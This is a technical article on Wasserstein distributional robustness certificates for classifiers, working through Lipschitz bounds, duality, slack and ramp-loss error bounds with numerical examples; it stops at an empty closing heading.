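# Robustness certificates for classifiers under distribution shift, and what they assume about heavy-tailed inputs

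## What a certificate against distribution shift says

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a medical image or a row of figures about a loan applicant, and returns a label. Engineers fit it to labelled examples, then measure its performance on other examples they held back. This measurement predicts later performance only while later inputs resemble the examples, and they often stop resembling them, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner or a lender moves into a new region. Such a change is called distribution shift. A distributional robustness certificate is a number, computed from the classifier and its data, with a proof that the classifier's average loss is no larger than this number on every data distribution within a stated distance of the original one.

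The loss is a score for a single prediction. In the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. The expected loss, or risk, is the average loss over a distribution of inputs and labels. The training and test examples come from the source distribution P. Engineers can't observe P directly; they have only the sample distribution P_N, which puts equal weight on each of the N observed examples. Once deployed, the classifier is used on examples from the shifted distribution Q, which is usually unknown in advance.

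Because Q is unknown, the certificate has to cover a whole set of candidates. This uncertainty set usually contains every distribution within some radius r of P or of P_N. The worst-case risk is the largest expected loss over the set:

worst-case risk = sup { E_Q[ℓ] : distance(Q, P) ≤ r }

Here ℓ is the loss, E_Q is the average under Q, and "sup" means the least upper bound. For most models, nobody can compute this quantity exactly. A certificate is any computable number that is provably at least as large, and possibly much larger. A certified error rate of "at most 130%" is true but vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

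### Measuring the distance

The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance, which Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe as the least cost of turning one pile of dirt into another. A plan for moving the dirt is a coupling: a joint distribution of two variables, x and x′, in which x alone follows the first distribution and x′ alone follows the second. The distance of order p is

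W_p(P, Q) = ( min over couplings of E[‖x − x′‖^p] )^(1/p)

In a simple example, P has half its mass at 0 and half at 2, and Q has half at 1 and half at 5. One coupling sends 0 to 1 and 2 to 5, an average distance of ½·1 + ½·3 = 2. The crossed coupling sends 0 to 5 and 2 to 1, an average distance of ½·5 + ½·1 = 3. Every other coupling is a mixture of these two, so W_1 = 2. The first coupling is also optimal for p = 2, which gives W_2 = √(½·1 + ½·9) ≈ 2.24. As p goes to infinity, only the longest move counts, so W_∞ = 3.

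The order p affects which shifts a Wasserstein ball contains. If all the mass starts at 0, moving all of it by 1 gives a W_1 distance of 1, and so does moving one hundredth of it by 100. The W_2 distance is still 1 for the first change but 10 for the second. A W_1 ball therefore contains distributions with a little mass very far away that a W_2 ball of the same radius excludes.

### Heavy tails

Distant points make the tails of the distribution matter. The moment of order k is the expectation of ‖x‖^k, and Kuhn and colleagues note that W_p is finite whenever both distributions have finite moments of order p. Some common distributions lack finite moments of order p. The table gives the standard facts about moments for five distributions on the real line.

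| Distribution | Finite moments | E[exp(t‖x‖)] for small t > 0 | E[exp(‖x‖^a)] for some a > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | all orders | finite | finite |
| Exponential | all orders | finite | infinite |
| Log-normal | all orders | infinite | infinite |
| Student-t, ν degrees of freedom | orders below ν | infinite | infinite |
| Pareto, tail index α | orders below α | infinite | infinite |

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are so frequent that the exponential moment in the third column is infinite for every t > 0. That makes the last three rows heavy-tailed, though to very different degrees. A log-normal variable has a mean, a variance and every higher moment. A Pareto variable with tail index 1.5 has a mean and no finite variance, and with an index of 1 or less it lacks even a finite mean. (The tail index is the α in a tail that falls like x^(−α).)

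Statisticians usually count the exponential distribution as light-tailed, but it fails the stricter condition in the last column. That condition is what "light-tailed" means in the literature on certificates, and the standard step from sample to source assumes it. Pixel values have a fixed range and so have no tail, whereas payment amounts and insurance claims may well have a heavy one.

### The three terms

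Besides a distance, the best-known certificate needs a limit on how fast the loss can change. This limit is the loss's Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. For example, a linear classifier predicts the sign of a score w·x, and its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·(w·x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. The loss is zero when y·(w·x) is at least 1 and rises linearly as y·(w·x) falls below 1.

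Suppose w = (3, 4) and the input (0.1, 0.1) has label +1. The score is 0.7 and the loss is 0.3. Moving the input a distance of 0.1 directly against w, to (0.04, 0.02), lowers the score to 0.2 and raises the loss to 0.8. The loss grows by 0.5 over a distance of 0.1, a ratio of 5, which is the length of w. No move raises the loss by more per unit of distance, so L = 5. L depends on how we measure distance. If the size of a move is its largest change in any one coordinate, L is the sum of the absolute weights, 7. In general, L equals the dual norm of w, which is the largest score w can give to an input of size 1.

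If no move raises the loss by more than L times its length, and the average move is at most r, then the average loss rises by at most L·r. Adding an allowance for having only a sample gives the usual certificate:

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ measured loss + L·r + sampling error

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde et al., 2026) states the inequality in this form, and *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) calls the sum of the first two terms the Lipschitz certificate. The measured loss covers the mistakes the classifier already makes on familiar data. The product L·r accounts for the move from P to Q. The sampling error accounts for the chance that the N examples make P look easier than it is. Because of this last term, the inequality holds only with a stated probability, such as 95%.

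Suppose the loss is the same hinge loss capped at 1, so L is still 5, and that the measured loss is 0.12 and the sampling error is 0.03. At a radius of 0.02 the certificate is 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.25. At a radius of 0.2 it is 1.15, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1. The certificate's usefulness therefore depends on whether the real shift is closer to 0.02 or 0.2, which cannot be determined from the inequality.

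The third term is easy to overlook. Some authors fold it into the second by drawing the ball around P_N and widening it until it contains P with high probability. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove a related three-term bound, with a penalty in place of L. They concede that their sampling term may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications. They omit it when they plot their certificate against the worst loss found on test data, so the plotted curve, though informative, is not the full bound that their theorem proves.

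### Where the idea came from

Most of this theory developed in operations research. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann credit Herbert Scarf with the first step, a 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Soyster proposed dropping probabilities and preparing for the worst single value in a set. Researchers neglected this approach, called robust optimisation, until the late 1990s. It can be very cautious because it treats every value in the set alike. Distributionally robust optimisation keeps the probabilities and looks for the decision with the best expected result under the worst distribution in a set.

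The early sets fixed a few moments, as Scarf had done. But very different distributions can share those moments, so from about 2013 researchers turned to neighbourhoods of the sample distribution, including Wasserstein balls.

Machine-learning papers from 2017 and 2018 applied this to neural networks. Sinha and colleagues trained networks on worst-case perturbations of their data and derived the certificate from the same computation. Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness*, bounded the worst-case risk of a deep network through the Lipschitz constants of its layers. The operations researchers had wanted to choose a decision, but a certificate requires only the inner half of their problem, which is to bound the risk of a fixed classifier under the worst distribution.

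### One input, one test, one distribution

Much of the literature on "certified robustness" is about a narrower guarantee, which covers one input at a time. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on Lipschitz networks, explains that a certificate for one input is a lower bound on the distance from that input to the decision boundary. For the linear classifier above, the input (0.1, 0.1) has a score of 0.7, so it lies 0.7/5 = 0.14 from the boundary, and no shorter move can flip the prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, and the 0.14 bound applies only to that input.

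Such worst cases can be averaged over a dataset, with every point allowed to move by up to r. Chu shows that this average equals the worst-case risk over a W_∞ ball, up to an arbitrarily small enlargement of r. A W_1 ball of the same radius is larger because it limits only the average distance the points move. With 100 points and r = 0.1, one point may move by 10 if the other 99 stay put. Cranko and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk over the W_1 ball is at least as large as the average per-input worst case, so a bound on that risk also bounds the average. The reverse does not hold, so certifying many inputs to a distance of 0.14 does not give a certificate for a W_1 ball.

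Testing a classifier on shifted data is different from certifying it. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated Google's mammography system on records from five British screening services. The system recalled 10.9% of the women imaged on a newer Hologic machine, against 6.3% on an older Hologic model. The two groups were different women, so the machine may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers later ran the system silently at two London services, recall rates reached 11.3% and 12.3%, and they had to reset the decision threshold.

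Results like these are direct evidence about one particular Q, with no Lipschitz constant and no slack, but they give no guarantee for the next machine. A certificate would cover every machine whose images stay within the radius, but its bound may be far above the real loss, and someone would still have to show that the new images stay within the radius. A failed search for bad cases is not a certificate either, because, as Gokavarapu and colleagues point out, a heuristic attack can find nothing even when a damaging input exists.

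### Kinds of shift

Suppose the hospital replaces its scanner and nothing else changes, so each patient's image looks different but the disease is the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this acquisition shift. The certificate fits this case best because every input moves a little and keeps its label.

Suppose instead that the hospital keeps the old scanner but starts to receive referrals from other clinics, so that cancer rises from 1% of patients to 3% while tumours look the same as before. This is prevalence shift, or label shift, which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines as a change in label frequencies while the distribution of inputs within each label stays fixed. The mix of patients can also change. If the classifier errs on 2% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and the older share grows from 10% to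 50%, the overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 11%, although the classifier does no worse on either group.

The remedies also differ. Engineers can often reduce acquisition shift by normalising image intensities, and can correct for prevalence shift by reweighting the labels if they know the new frequencies. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that methods which work against acquisition shift fail under prevalence shift. Real shifts also occur together. In one example from Castro and colleagues, a model trained on 3-tesla research scans of mostly older patients is used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines, which changes both the images and the population.

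Which of these shifts a certificate covers depends on the cost the distance assigns to changing a label, written κ in Kuhn and colleagues' 2019 tutorial. Sinha and colleagues set κ to infinity when they want to perturb inputs only, and the hinge-loss calculation above implicitly does the same, because it keeps y fixed. If κ is infinite, any change in label frequencies puts Q infinitely far from P, so no finite radius covers the rise from 1% to 3%. If κ is finite, L must also account for the jump in loss when a label flips. A change in the patient mix can also put Q far from P, even if label frequencies stay the same, because the coupling has to move mass from one group's images to the other's.

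Gokavarapu and colleagues claim that L·r, with r measured on the inputs alone, covers covariate shift, in which the input distribution changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. In a simple counterexample, inputs at +0.01 always have a positive label, inputs at −0.01 always have a negative one, and 99% of the source is at +0.01. A classifier that always answers "positive" has L = 0 and an error rate of 1%. Swapping the two proportions moves the inputs by a W_1 of less than 0.02 and leaves the claimed bound at 1%, but raises the error rate to 99%. Their proof holds the label distribution fixed while the input moves, which is valid when a new scanner alters a patient's image but not when the patients themselves are different.

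## The Lipschitz bound: proof, equality and slack

If the distance accounts for both inputs and labels, the Lipschitz bound can be proved in three short steps, none of which requires the inputs to be bounded.

### The proof from a coupling

Write z = (x, y) for an input with its label. Let the cost of moving z to z′ be ‖x′ − x‖ if the labels agree and infinite if they differ. Suppose that, for each label, the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most L in the input, and that Q lies within a W_1 distance r of P. Take the cheapest coupling, in which z follows P and z′ follows Q. Then

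E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = E[ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z)] ≤ E[L·‖x′ − x‖] ≤ L·r

The equality holds because z and z′ have the distributions P and Q. The two inequalities follow from the definitions of L and W_1.

The proof assumes that the loss has a finite mean under P and that L and the W_1 distance are finite. The inputs can be unbounded and heavy-tailed, the loss can be non-convex, and P need not have a mean. For example, a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom has no mean, but if a recalibrated sensor adds 0.02 to every reading, the W_1 distance between the old and new readings is 0.02. A capped hinge loss with L = 5 then rises by at most 0.10 on average. The uncapped hinge loss has an infinite mean under the same distribution, so the bound puts no finite limit on it.

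*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) assumes light tails only for the step from the sample to the source distribution, a step that the inequality above doesn't involve.

The bound also holds for Wasserstein balls of every order p > 1. The average length of a move is at most the p-th root of the average p-th power of the length, so a W_p ball lies inside the W_1 ball with the same center and radius.

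No proof that uses only L and r can give a bound below L·r, so a smaller certificate requires more knowledge of the particular loss. This follows from a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn restate for unbounded distributions. The theorem equates W_1(P, Q) with the largest difference between the means under P and Q of any function with Lipschitz constant 1. For every pair P and Q, there is therefore a loss with Lipschitz constant L whose means differ by L·W_1(P, Q), or by an amount arbitrarily close to it.

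Requiring L to be finite is a real restriction. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with the squared loss x² on the real line, where P puts all its mass at 0. Moving a share r/D of that mass to the point D gives a W_1 distance of r whatever D is, but the expected loss becomes (r/D)·D² = r·D, which grows without limit as D does. The worst-case risk is therefore infinite for every positive radius.

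### The dual formula

The worst-case risk is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, most of which nobody could write down. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, turned it into a minimum over a single number:

worst-case risk = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γ·r + E_P[ sup_z { ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z₀) } ] }

Here z₀ is an example drawn from P, and c(z, z₀) is the cost of moving it to z. For a W_1 ball, c is the distance between z₀ and z. For a W_p ball, c is that distance raised to the power p, and r^p replaces r.

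The multiplier γ is a penalty per unit of transport cost. An imagined adversary moves each example z₀ to the point where the loss minus this penalty is largest. The expectation averages these penalized losses over P, and γ·r is the largest possible average penalty when the average transport cost is at most r.

Half of the formula takes one line. For any Q in the ball, with its cheapest coupling, and for any price γ,

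E_Q[ℓ] = E[ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z₀)] + γ·E[c(z, z₀)] ≤ E_P[ sup_z { ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z₀) } ] + γ·r

So every γ gives a valid certificate, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser. Fixing γ in advance gives Sinha and colleagues' penalty certificate.

The hard half of the proof is showing that the best γ leaves no gap. Blanchet and Murthy prove this for any loss that is integrable under P and upper semicontinuous, meaning that at a jump it takes the higher of the two values. The cost must be non-negative, lower semicontinuous and zero only when the point does not move. They work in spaces general enough to include whole random paths, because they wanted to bound an insurer's probability of ruin. Their only condition on tails is that the loss has a finite mean under P.

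*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) derives the same formula in a way that is easier to picture. The worst-case risk, plotted against the radius r, is a concave curve, because if Q₁ lies within r₁ and Q₂ within r₂, their equal mixture lies within the average radius and has the average of their expected losses. A concave curve is the lower envelope of the straight lines above it. Each value of the dual variable γ gives one such line, with slope γ, and the dual formula takes the lowest of these lines at radius r.

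Setting γ = L in the W_1 formula gives the Lipschitz bound, which is a line in r with slope L. By the definition of L, ℓ(z) ≤ ℓ(z₀) + L·‖x − x₀‖ for every z, so ℓ(z) − L·‖x − x₀‖ is at most ℓ(z₀), with equality when the adversary leaves the example unchanged. The supremum is therefore ℓ(z₀), and the formula becomes E_P[ℓ] + L·r. Raising γ above L only makes the line steeper, so the bound is exact unless some γ below L gives a smaller value, in which case it is slack.

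### Mass that escapes to infinity

In the earlier hinge loss example, w = (3, 4) and L = 5. If P puts all its mass on the input (0.36, 0.48) with label +1, the score is 3, well above the minimum needed for a loss of 0. With r = 0.02, the Lipschitz certificate is 0 + 5·0.02 = 0.10.

In a W_1 ball, the adversary can move a small share of the mass a long way, so the bound is less cautious than it would seem from a uniform shift. Moving the whole mass by 0.02 lowers the score from 3 to 2.9 and leaves the loss at zero.

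| Share of mass moved | Distance moved | Loss at the new point | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 98 | 0.098 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 998 | 0.0998 |

If a share s of the mass moves, the distance is 0.02/s and the expected loss is 0.10 − 2s, once s is small enough for the loss to be positive. The loss falls short of 0.10 by 2s because the moved mass must first cross the flat part of the hinge. This shortfall vanishes as s shrinks, so the worst-case risk is exactly 0.10. No distribution in the ball attains it, because the distance grows without bound as s approaches zero.

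The dual formula gives the same answer. If the multiplier is below 5, the loss grows faster than the transport penalty as the input moves far in the direction of −w, so the supremum is infinite. The minimum is therefore at 5, the smallest multiplier that keeps the supremum finite.

The argument works for any convex loss on an unbounded space. The slope of a convex function along a straight line never decreases, so if the loss rises steeply at some point, it rises at least as steeply everywhere farther along that line. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, use this to show that, for linear classifiers with unbounded inputs and fixed labels, the worst-case risk around a sample is the measured loss plus r times the dual norm of w. Their result covers the hinge loss, a smoothed hinge and the logistic loss. They also construct the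 escaping distributions by moving a vanishing share of the mass at any one data point ever farther in the steepest direction.

If at least one data point already lies on the sloping part of the hinge, the adversary can get the full L·r by moving that whole point a finite distance, without sending any mass to infinity. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call this condition non-separability. When it holds, the worst case over the W_1 ball equals the worst case over moves of whole points with a shared budget. The logistic loss never satisfies the condition, because its slope only approaches its maximum at infinity.

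The assumption that labels are fixed matters here too. Take the earlier input (0.1, 0.1), with score 0.7 and loss 0.3, and suppose that flipping a label has transport cost κ = 0.1. A flip raises the loss to 1.7. With r = 0.02 the adversary can flip a fifth of the mass, which adds 0.2·1.4 = 0.28 to the expected loss, compared with 0.10 from moving inputs. If κ = 1, flips add less than moving inputs for the same transport cost, so the largest increase is again 0.10. On unbounded inputs the increase in loss from a flip grows with the score, so no finite L covers both inputs and labels, and the bound L·r fails. The exact worst-case value is still finite for any given sample, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compute it with a convex program.

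### When the equality breaks

The hinge example requires that an input of length 0.6 can move a distance of 200, which is imaginable for payment amounts but not for pixel values between 0 and 1.

Suppose both coordinates must stay between 0 and 1. No score can then fall below 0, so the loss for a positive label never exceeds 1. The adversary does best by sending one thirtieth of the mass to the origin, a distance of 0.6, for an expected loss of 0.033. In the dual formula, the optimal multiplier drops from 5 to 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. The certificate of 0.10 is still valid, but it is three times the worst-case expected loss, even though the loss is convex and its Lipschitz constant on the square is still 5.

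The order of the ball also matters. Over a W_2 ball of radius 0.02, the adversary does best by moving 1/1,600 of the mass a distance of 0.8, where the loss is 2. The expected loss is then 0.00125, one eightieth of the certificate. A W_2 ball limits the mean squared distance moved, so the adversary can no longer make the flat part of the hinge negligible by moving a tiny mass very far. The table compares these cases. P, L and r are the same throughout, so the Lipschitz certificate is 0.10 in every row.

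| Loss | Inputs allowed | Ball | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | all | W_1 | 0.10 |
| Hinge | coordinates from 0 to 1 | W_1 | 0.033 |
| Hinge capped at 1 | all | W_1 | 0.033 |
| Hinge | all | W_2 | 0.00125 |
| Hinge | all | W_∞ | 0 |

The slack depends on P as well as on the loss. The certificate is especially loose in this example because P lies entirely on the flat part of the loss. If P were on the sloping part instead, with loss 0.3 as at (0.1, 0.1), moving all the mass by 0.02 would add the full 0.10 to the expected loss in every row.

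Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, identify which losses give equality for every P and r. (DRO is distributionally robust optimisation.) For W_1 balls on an unbounded space, convexity is sufficient but not necessary. Equality holds if the loss increases along some direction out to infinity at an average rate equal to L or arbitrarily close to it. The loss's behaviour at intermediate distances doesn't matter, because the escaping mass moves past them.

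For p greater than 1, the condition is much stricter. Huang and colleagues prove that a convex loss gives a rise of exactly L·r for every P and every r only if it is a maximum of linear pieces that are all equally steep. The absolute value |w·x + b| meets this condition, but the hinge loss does not, because one of its pieces is flat. The hinge loss does give a rise of exactly L·r over a W_2 ball if one takes the root mean square of the loss instead of the mean. In the running example, moving a share s of the probability mass a distance of 0.02/√s then gives a rise of 0.10 − 2√s, which again tends to 0.10 as s tends to 0.

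The problem reduces to one dimension when a ball of input distributions can be replaced by a ball of distributions of y·f(x), the score times the label. Under the Euclidean distance, only linear and constant classifiers allow this for every P and every summary of risk that never falls when all the outcomes rise, such as a quantile. The Lipschitz bound may still be tight for some neural network at some P, but this has to be checked rather than assumed from the linear case.

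### How large the slack can be

Neural networks make the loss non-convex in the input, and for such losses Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, put a limit on the slack. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021, rests on the convex envelope of the loss, written ℓ_env here: the largest closed convex function that nowhere exceeds ℓ. Let L_env be its Lipschitz constant. Theorem 1 of the paper, slightly rearranged, is

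worst-case risk = E_P[ℓ] + L·r − Δ, where 0 ≤ Δ ≤ min{ L·r, (L − L_env)·r + E_P[ℓ − ℓ_env] }

The assumptions are that the loss ℓ is upper semicontinuous, with a finite mean under P and a finite L, and that the transport cost behaves like a norm. The lower limit Δ ≥ 0 is the Lipschitz bound, which follows from Blanchet and Murthy's dual formula. The upper limit comes from comparing ℓ with its convex envelope ℓ_env. Since ℓ is never below ℓ_env, its worst-case risk is at least that of ℓ_env. Because ℓ_env is convex, its worst-case risk is exactly E_P[ℓ_env] + L_env·r. Subtracting this from E_P[ℓ] + L·r gives the second expression in the braces. If ℓ is convex, that expression is zero and the Lipschitz bound is an equality.

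However, this limit on the slack is uninformative for many of the losses that people want to certify, such as a loss capped at 1 or an error rate smoothed to have a finite slope. A convex function on the whole space that is bounded above must be constant, so the envelope of such a loss is constant and L_env is 0. The limit is then L·r, which is the entire Lipschitz term.

The limit on the slack can also be loose when the loss is unbounded. Suppose the loss is the W-shaped function | |x| − 1 | on the real line, and all of P sits at 0. The envelope flattens the central peak to 0, so L = L_env = 1 and ℓ − ℓ_env is 1 at the origin. For a radius r below 1, the theorem allows a slack of r, which is the whole Lipschitz term. But the true slack is zero because the loss grows at rate 1 far from the origin and a small amount of mass can be moved there, as the condition of Huang and colleagues implies.

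Cranko and colleagues describe their limit on the slack as tight for a large family of non-convex losses, including upper semicontinuous losses on a compact set such as images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Their proof puts all of P at the point where the loss is largest. No shift can raise the expected loss from there, but the certificate still adds L·r, so the slack is the full L·r, the largest it can be. This shows that no smaller limit on the slack can hold for every P on the set, but not that the certificate is close to the worst-case risk.

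If all inputs, including shifted ones, must lie in a compact set, the Lipschitz constant L only needs to hold between points in that set. A classifier that is steep only for images outside the set then gets a smaller L, and the bound remains valid.

Cranko and colleagues tested the bound on 100 random classifiers, each a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian bumps centred on images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They drew the weights uniformly between −2 and 2 and set the width of the bumps to the median distance between images. For each classifier they plotted the measured loss plus L·r against the average loss after an attack by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that raises the loss while keeping it within r of the original. The points lie close to the diagonal, so the bound had little slack for these classifiers.

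This evidence is stronger than it may look, because a weak attack could only have made the gap between the attack loss and the certificate look larger. The loss an attack finds for each image is at most the true worst loss for that image. The average of these worst losses is at most the worst-case risk over the W_1 ball, which is at most the certificate. If the average attack loss is close to the certificate, the average worst loss and the worst-case risk must be too. Theorem 1 doesn't explain the result, however. A sum of Gaussian bumps is bounded, so its envelope is constant and the theorem's limit on the slack is again the full L·r.

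A likelier explanation is that such wide bumps make very smooth functions, whose slope near a typical image is close to their maximum slope. The classifiers were random and had not been trained to separate the digits. A deep network fitted to data can be nearly flat around most images and steep in a few places, and the plot gives little evidence about that case.

### Training against the bound

Since the certificate grows with L, an obvious idea is to train the classifier to keep L small, by minimising

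measured loss + r·L

For a linear classifier with a hinge or logistic loss, fixed labels and unbounded inputs, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues' equality shows that the Lipschitz-regularised objective is identical to the worst-case risk over the W_1 ball of radius r around the sample. Training therefore finds the classifier with the smallest worst-case risk. The usual support vector machine penalises the squared length of the weights instead, but for each r, some strength of that penalty gives the same solution. This interpretation treats every training label as exact, which Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues doubt is tenable in most applications.

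For neural networks, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove only an inequality, with an upper bound on L in place of L. Cranko and colleagues also have equality only when the loss is convex in the input, despite the word "equals" in their title. Outside that case, training reduces an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The final value of the objective is still a valid certificate for the ball around the sample, because the coupling proof applies to any classifier, however it was trained. But the classifier with the lowest upper bound may not have the lowest worst-case risk.

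Suppose that network A has a measured loss of 0.05 and L = 5, and network B has a measured loss of 0.10 and L = 2. At r = 0.02 their certificates are 0.15 and 0.14, so the regularised objective is lower for B. Suppose also that A is steep only in a small region that probability mass must move far to reach, so its true worst-case risk is 0.07, while B's bound is exact. Training against the bound then favours B, even though its worst-case risk is twice that of A.

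## From bounds on loss to bounds on error rates

People who rely on a classifier usually want to know how often it is wrong, but the Lipschitz bound doesn't directly limit the error rate. The error rate is the mean of the zero-one loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily short distance at the decision boundary. L is therefore infinite, and so is L·r for every positive radius.

### The ramp loss

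The standard remedy is to bound a slightly larger loss that has a finite slope. Let d be the distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, with the label held fixed, so that d = 0 for an existing mistake. The ramp loss with margin m is

ramp_m = max(0, 1 − d/m)

This loss is 1 on every mistake, falls in a straight line as d grows, and reaches 0 at distance m. It is never below the zero-one loss, so its mean is never below the error rate. Moving an input changes d by at most the length of the move, so the ramp loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/m. For fixed labels, the Lipschitz bound becomes

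error rate under Q ≤ E_P[ramp_m] + r/m

Narrowing the margin brings the first term closer to the true error rate under P but makes the second term larger.

The previous examples already use a ramp loss. For a linear classifier, when the score y·(w·x) is positive, d is the score divided by the dual norm of w. With w = (3, 4), the dual norm is 5, so the hinge loss capped at 1 is the ramp loss with margin 1/5 = 0.2. The certificate of 0.25 at a radius of 0.02 also limits the error rate to 25%.

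For a deep network, computing d exactly is usually too hard, but a lower bound is enough because underestimating d never lowers the ramp loss. One such bound is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels, divided by the Lipschitz constant of this difference.

### Ten points and a budget

Suppose a classifier correctly labels ten sample points, which lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 from the decision boundary. Each point has probability 0.1. The radius is r = 0.05, labels are fixed, and a point on the boundary counts as a mistake.

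Under W_1, an adversary maximizing the error rate can move probability mass as long as mass times distance totals at most 0.05. Each unit of mass that reaches the boundary adds the same amount to the error rate, so the adversary moves the nearest mass first. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, identify this as a fractional knapsack problem, for which this nearest-first rule is optimal.

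| Distance to boundary | Mass moved | Transport cost | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.02 | 26.7% |
| 0.4 to 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 26.7% |

The budget runs out two thirds of the way through the third point, so the worst-case error is 26.7%.

Under W_2, the total of mass moved times squared distance can be at most r² = 0.0025. Moving the nearest point to the boundary uses 0.1·0.01 = 0.001 of this. The remaining 0.0015 is enough to move 0.0015/0.04 = 0.0375 of mass from the second point, so the worst-case error is 13.75%. Under W_∞, no mass can move farther than 0.05, so no point reaches the boundary and the worst-case error is 0%.

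### Why the best margin is exact

For the same ten points, the ramp bound depends on the margin as follows.

| Margin m | Mean ramp loss | r/m | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 26.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 27.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 30% |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 50% |

At m = 0.3 the bound equals the exact W_1 value. To see why, take any mass s that the adversary moves over a distance d to the boundary, and split it into two parts:

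s = s·(1 − d/m) + s·d/m

Over the whole plan, the second parts sum to at most r/m, because the total transport cost is at most r, and the first parts sum to at most the mean ramp loss. Both bounds are attained if the adversary uses the whole budget, moves all the mass nearer than m and moves none from beyond m. The plan that moves the nearest mass first does this when m is the distance at which the budget runs out, here 0.3.

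Ho-Nguyen and Wright state the general result, which is the dual formula applied to the zero-one loss:

worst-case error = inf over t > 0 of { r·t + E_P[max(0, 1 − t·d)] }

With t = 1/m, this is the ramp bound at its best margin. It holds for any P, not just for a sample, and it does not require the inputs to have finite moments because the ramp loss lies between 0 and 1. For W_2, d² replaces d and r² replaces r. The best t for the ten points is then 1/0.04 = 25, which gives 0.0625 + 0.075 = 13.75%. The ordinary ramp bound is also valid for the W_2 ball, but it gives 26.7%, almost twice the exact value.

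The formula also shows why no single L could work for the error rate. Replace the ten points by a continuous distribution whose distances d are uniform between 0 and 1. Moving all the mass nearer than m uses m²/2 of the budget r, so the largest possible m, which is also the worst-case error, is √(2r). At r = 0.05 this is 31.6%, and a radius a hundred times smaller reduces it only tenfold, to 3.2%. The curve is infinitely steep at r = 0, so no straight line that starts at the true error rate can lie above it. The ramp bound avoids this problem by adding a positive amount to the measured error even at r = 0.

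For linear classifiers, Ho-Nguyen and Wright turn the exact formula into a training objective, the mean ramp loss of the score plus r times the dual norm of w. The only difference from the hinge-loss objective of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues is that each example's loss is capped at 1. The cap limits the influence of mislabelled points far on the wrong side of the boundary, and in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments the ramp objective worked better than the hinge loss on data with such points. The cap also makes the objective non-convex. Standard descent methods still appeared to reach the global minimum, but Ho-Nguyen and Wright's proof that this minimum is the only stationary point covers only a class of spherically symmetric distributions.

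### Certificates from other losses

A certificate for the uncapped hinge loss also bounds the error rate, since the hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake. A certificate for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for neural networks, bounds the error rate when divided by log 2 ≈ 0.69, because cross-entropy is at least log 2 whenever the right label doesn't have the strictly highest score.

Such bounds are valid, but they can rank classifiers wrongly. Suppose classifier A gets every input right by a tiny margin, with a cross-entropy just under 0.69 on each. Classifier B gives both labels the same score on 90% of inputs, which counts as an error, and is right with near certainty on the rest. B's mean cross-entropy is about 0.62, lower than A's, although its error rate is 90% and A's is zero. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that such reversals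 can also occur in the worst-case risks, at every positive radius and for every order p. Their theorem covers cross-entropy, the hinge loss and a wide family of losses that depend on the score margin.

A ramp loss with a fixed score margin also belongs to this family. Two ramp certificates with the same score margin are both valid, but the classifier with the smaller certificate may have the larger worst-case error. The exact formula avoids this problem because it measures distance in the input space and chooses the best margin for each classifier separately.

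### Adversarial risk and the order of the ball

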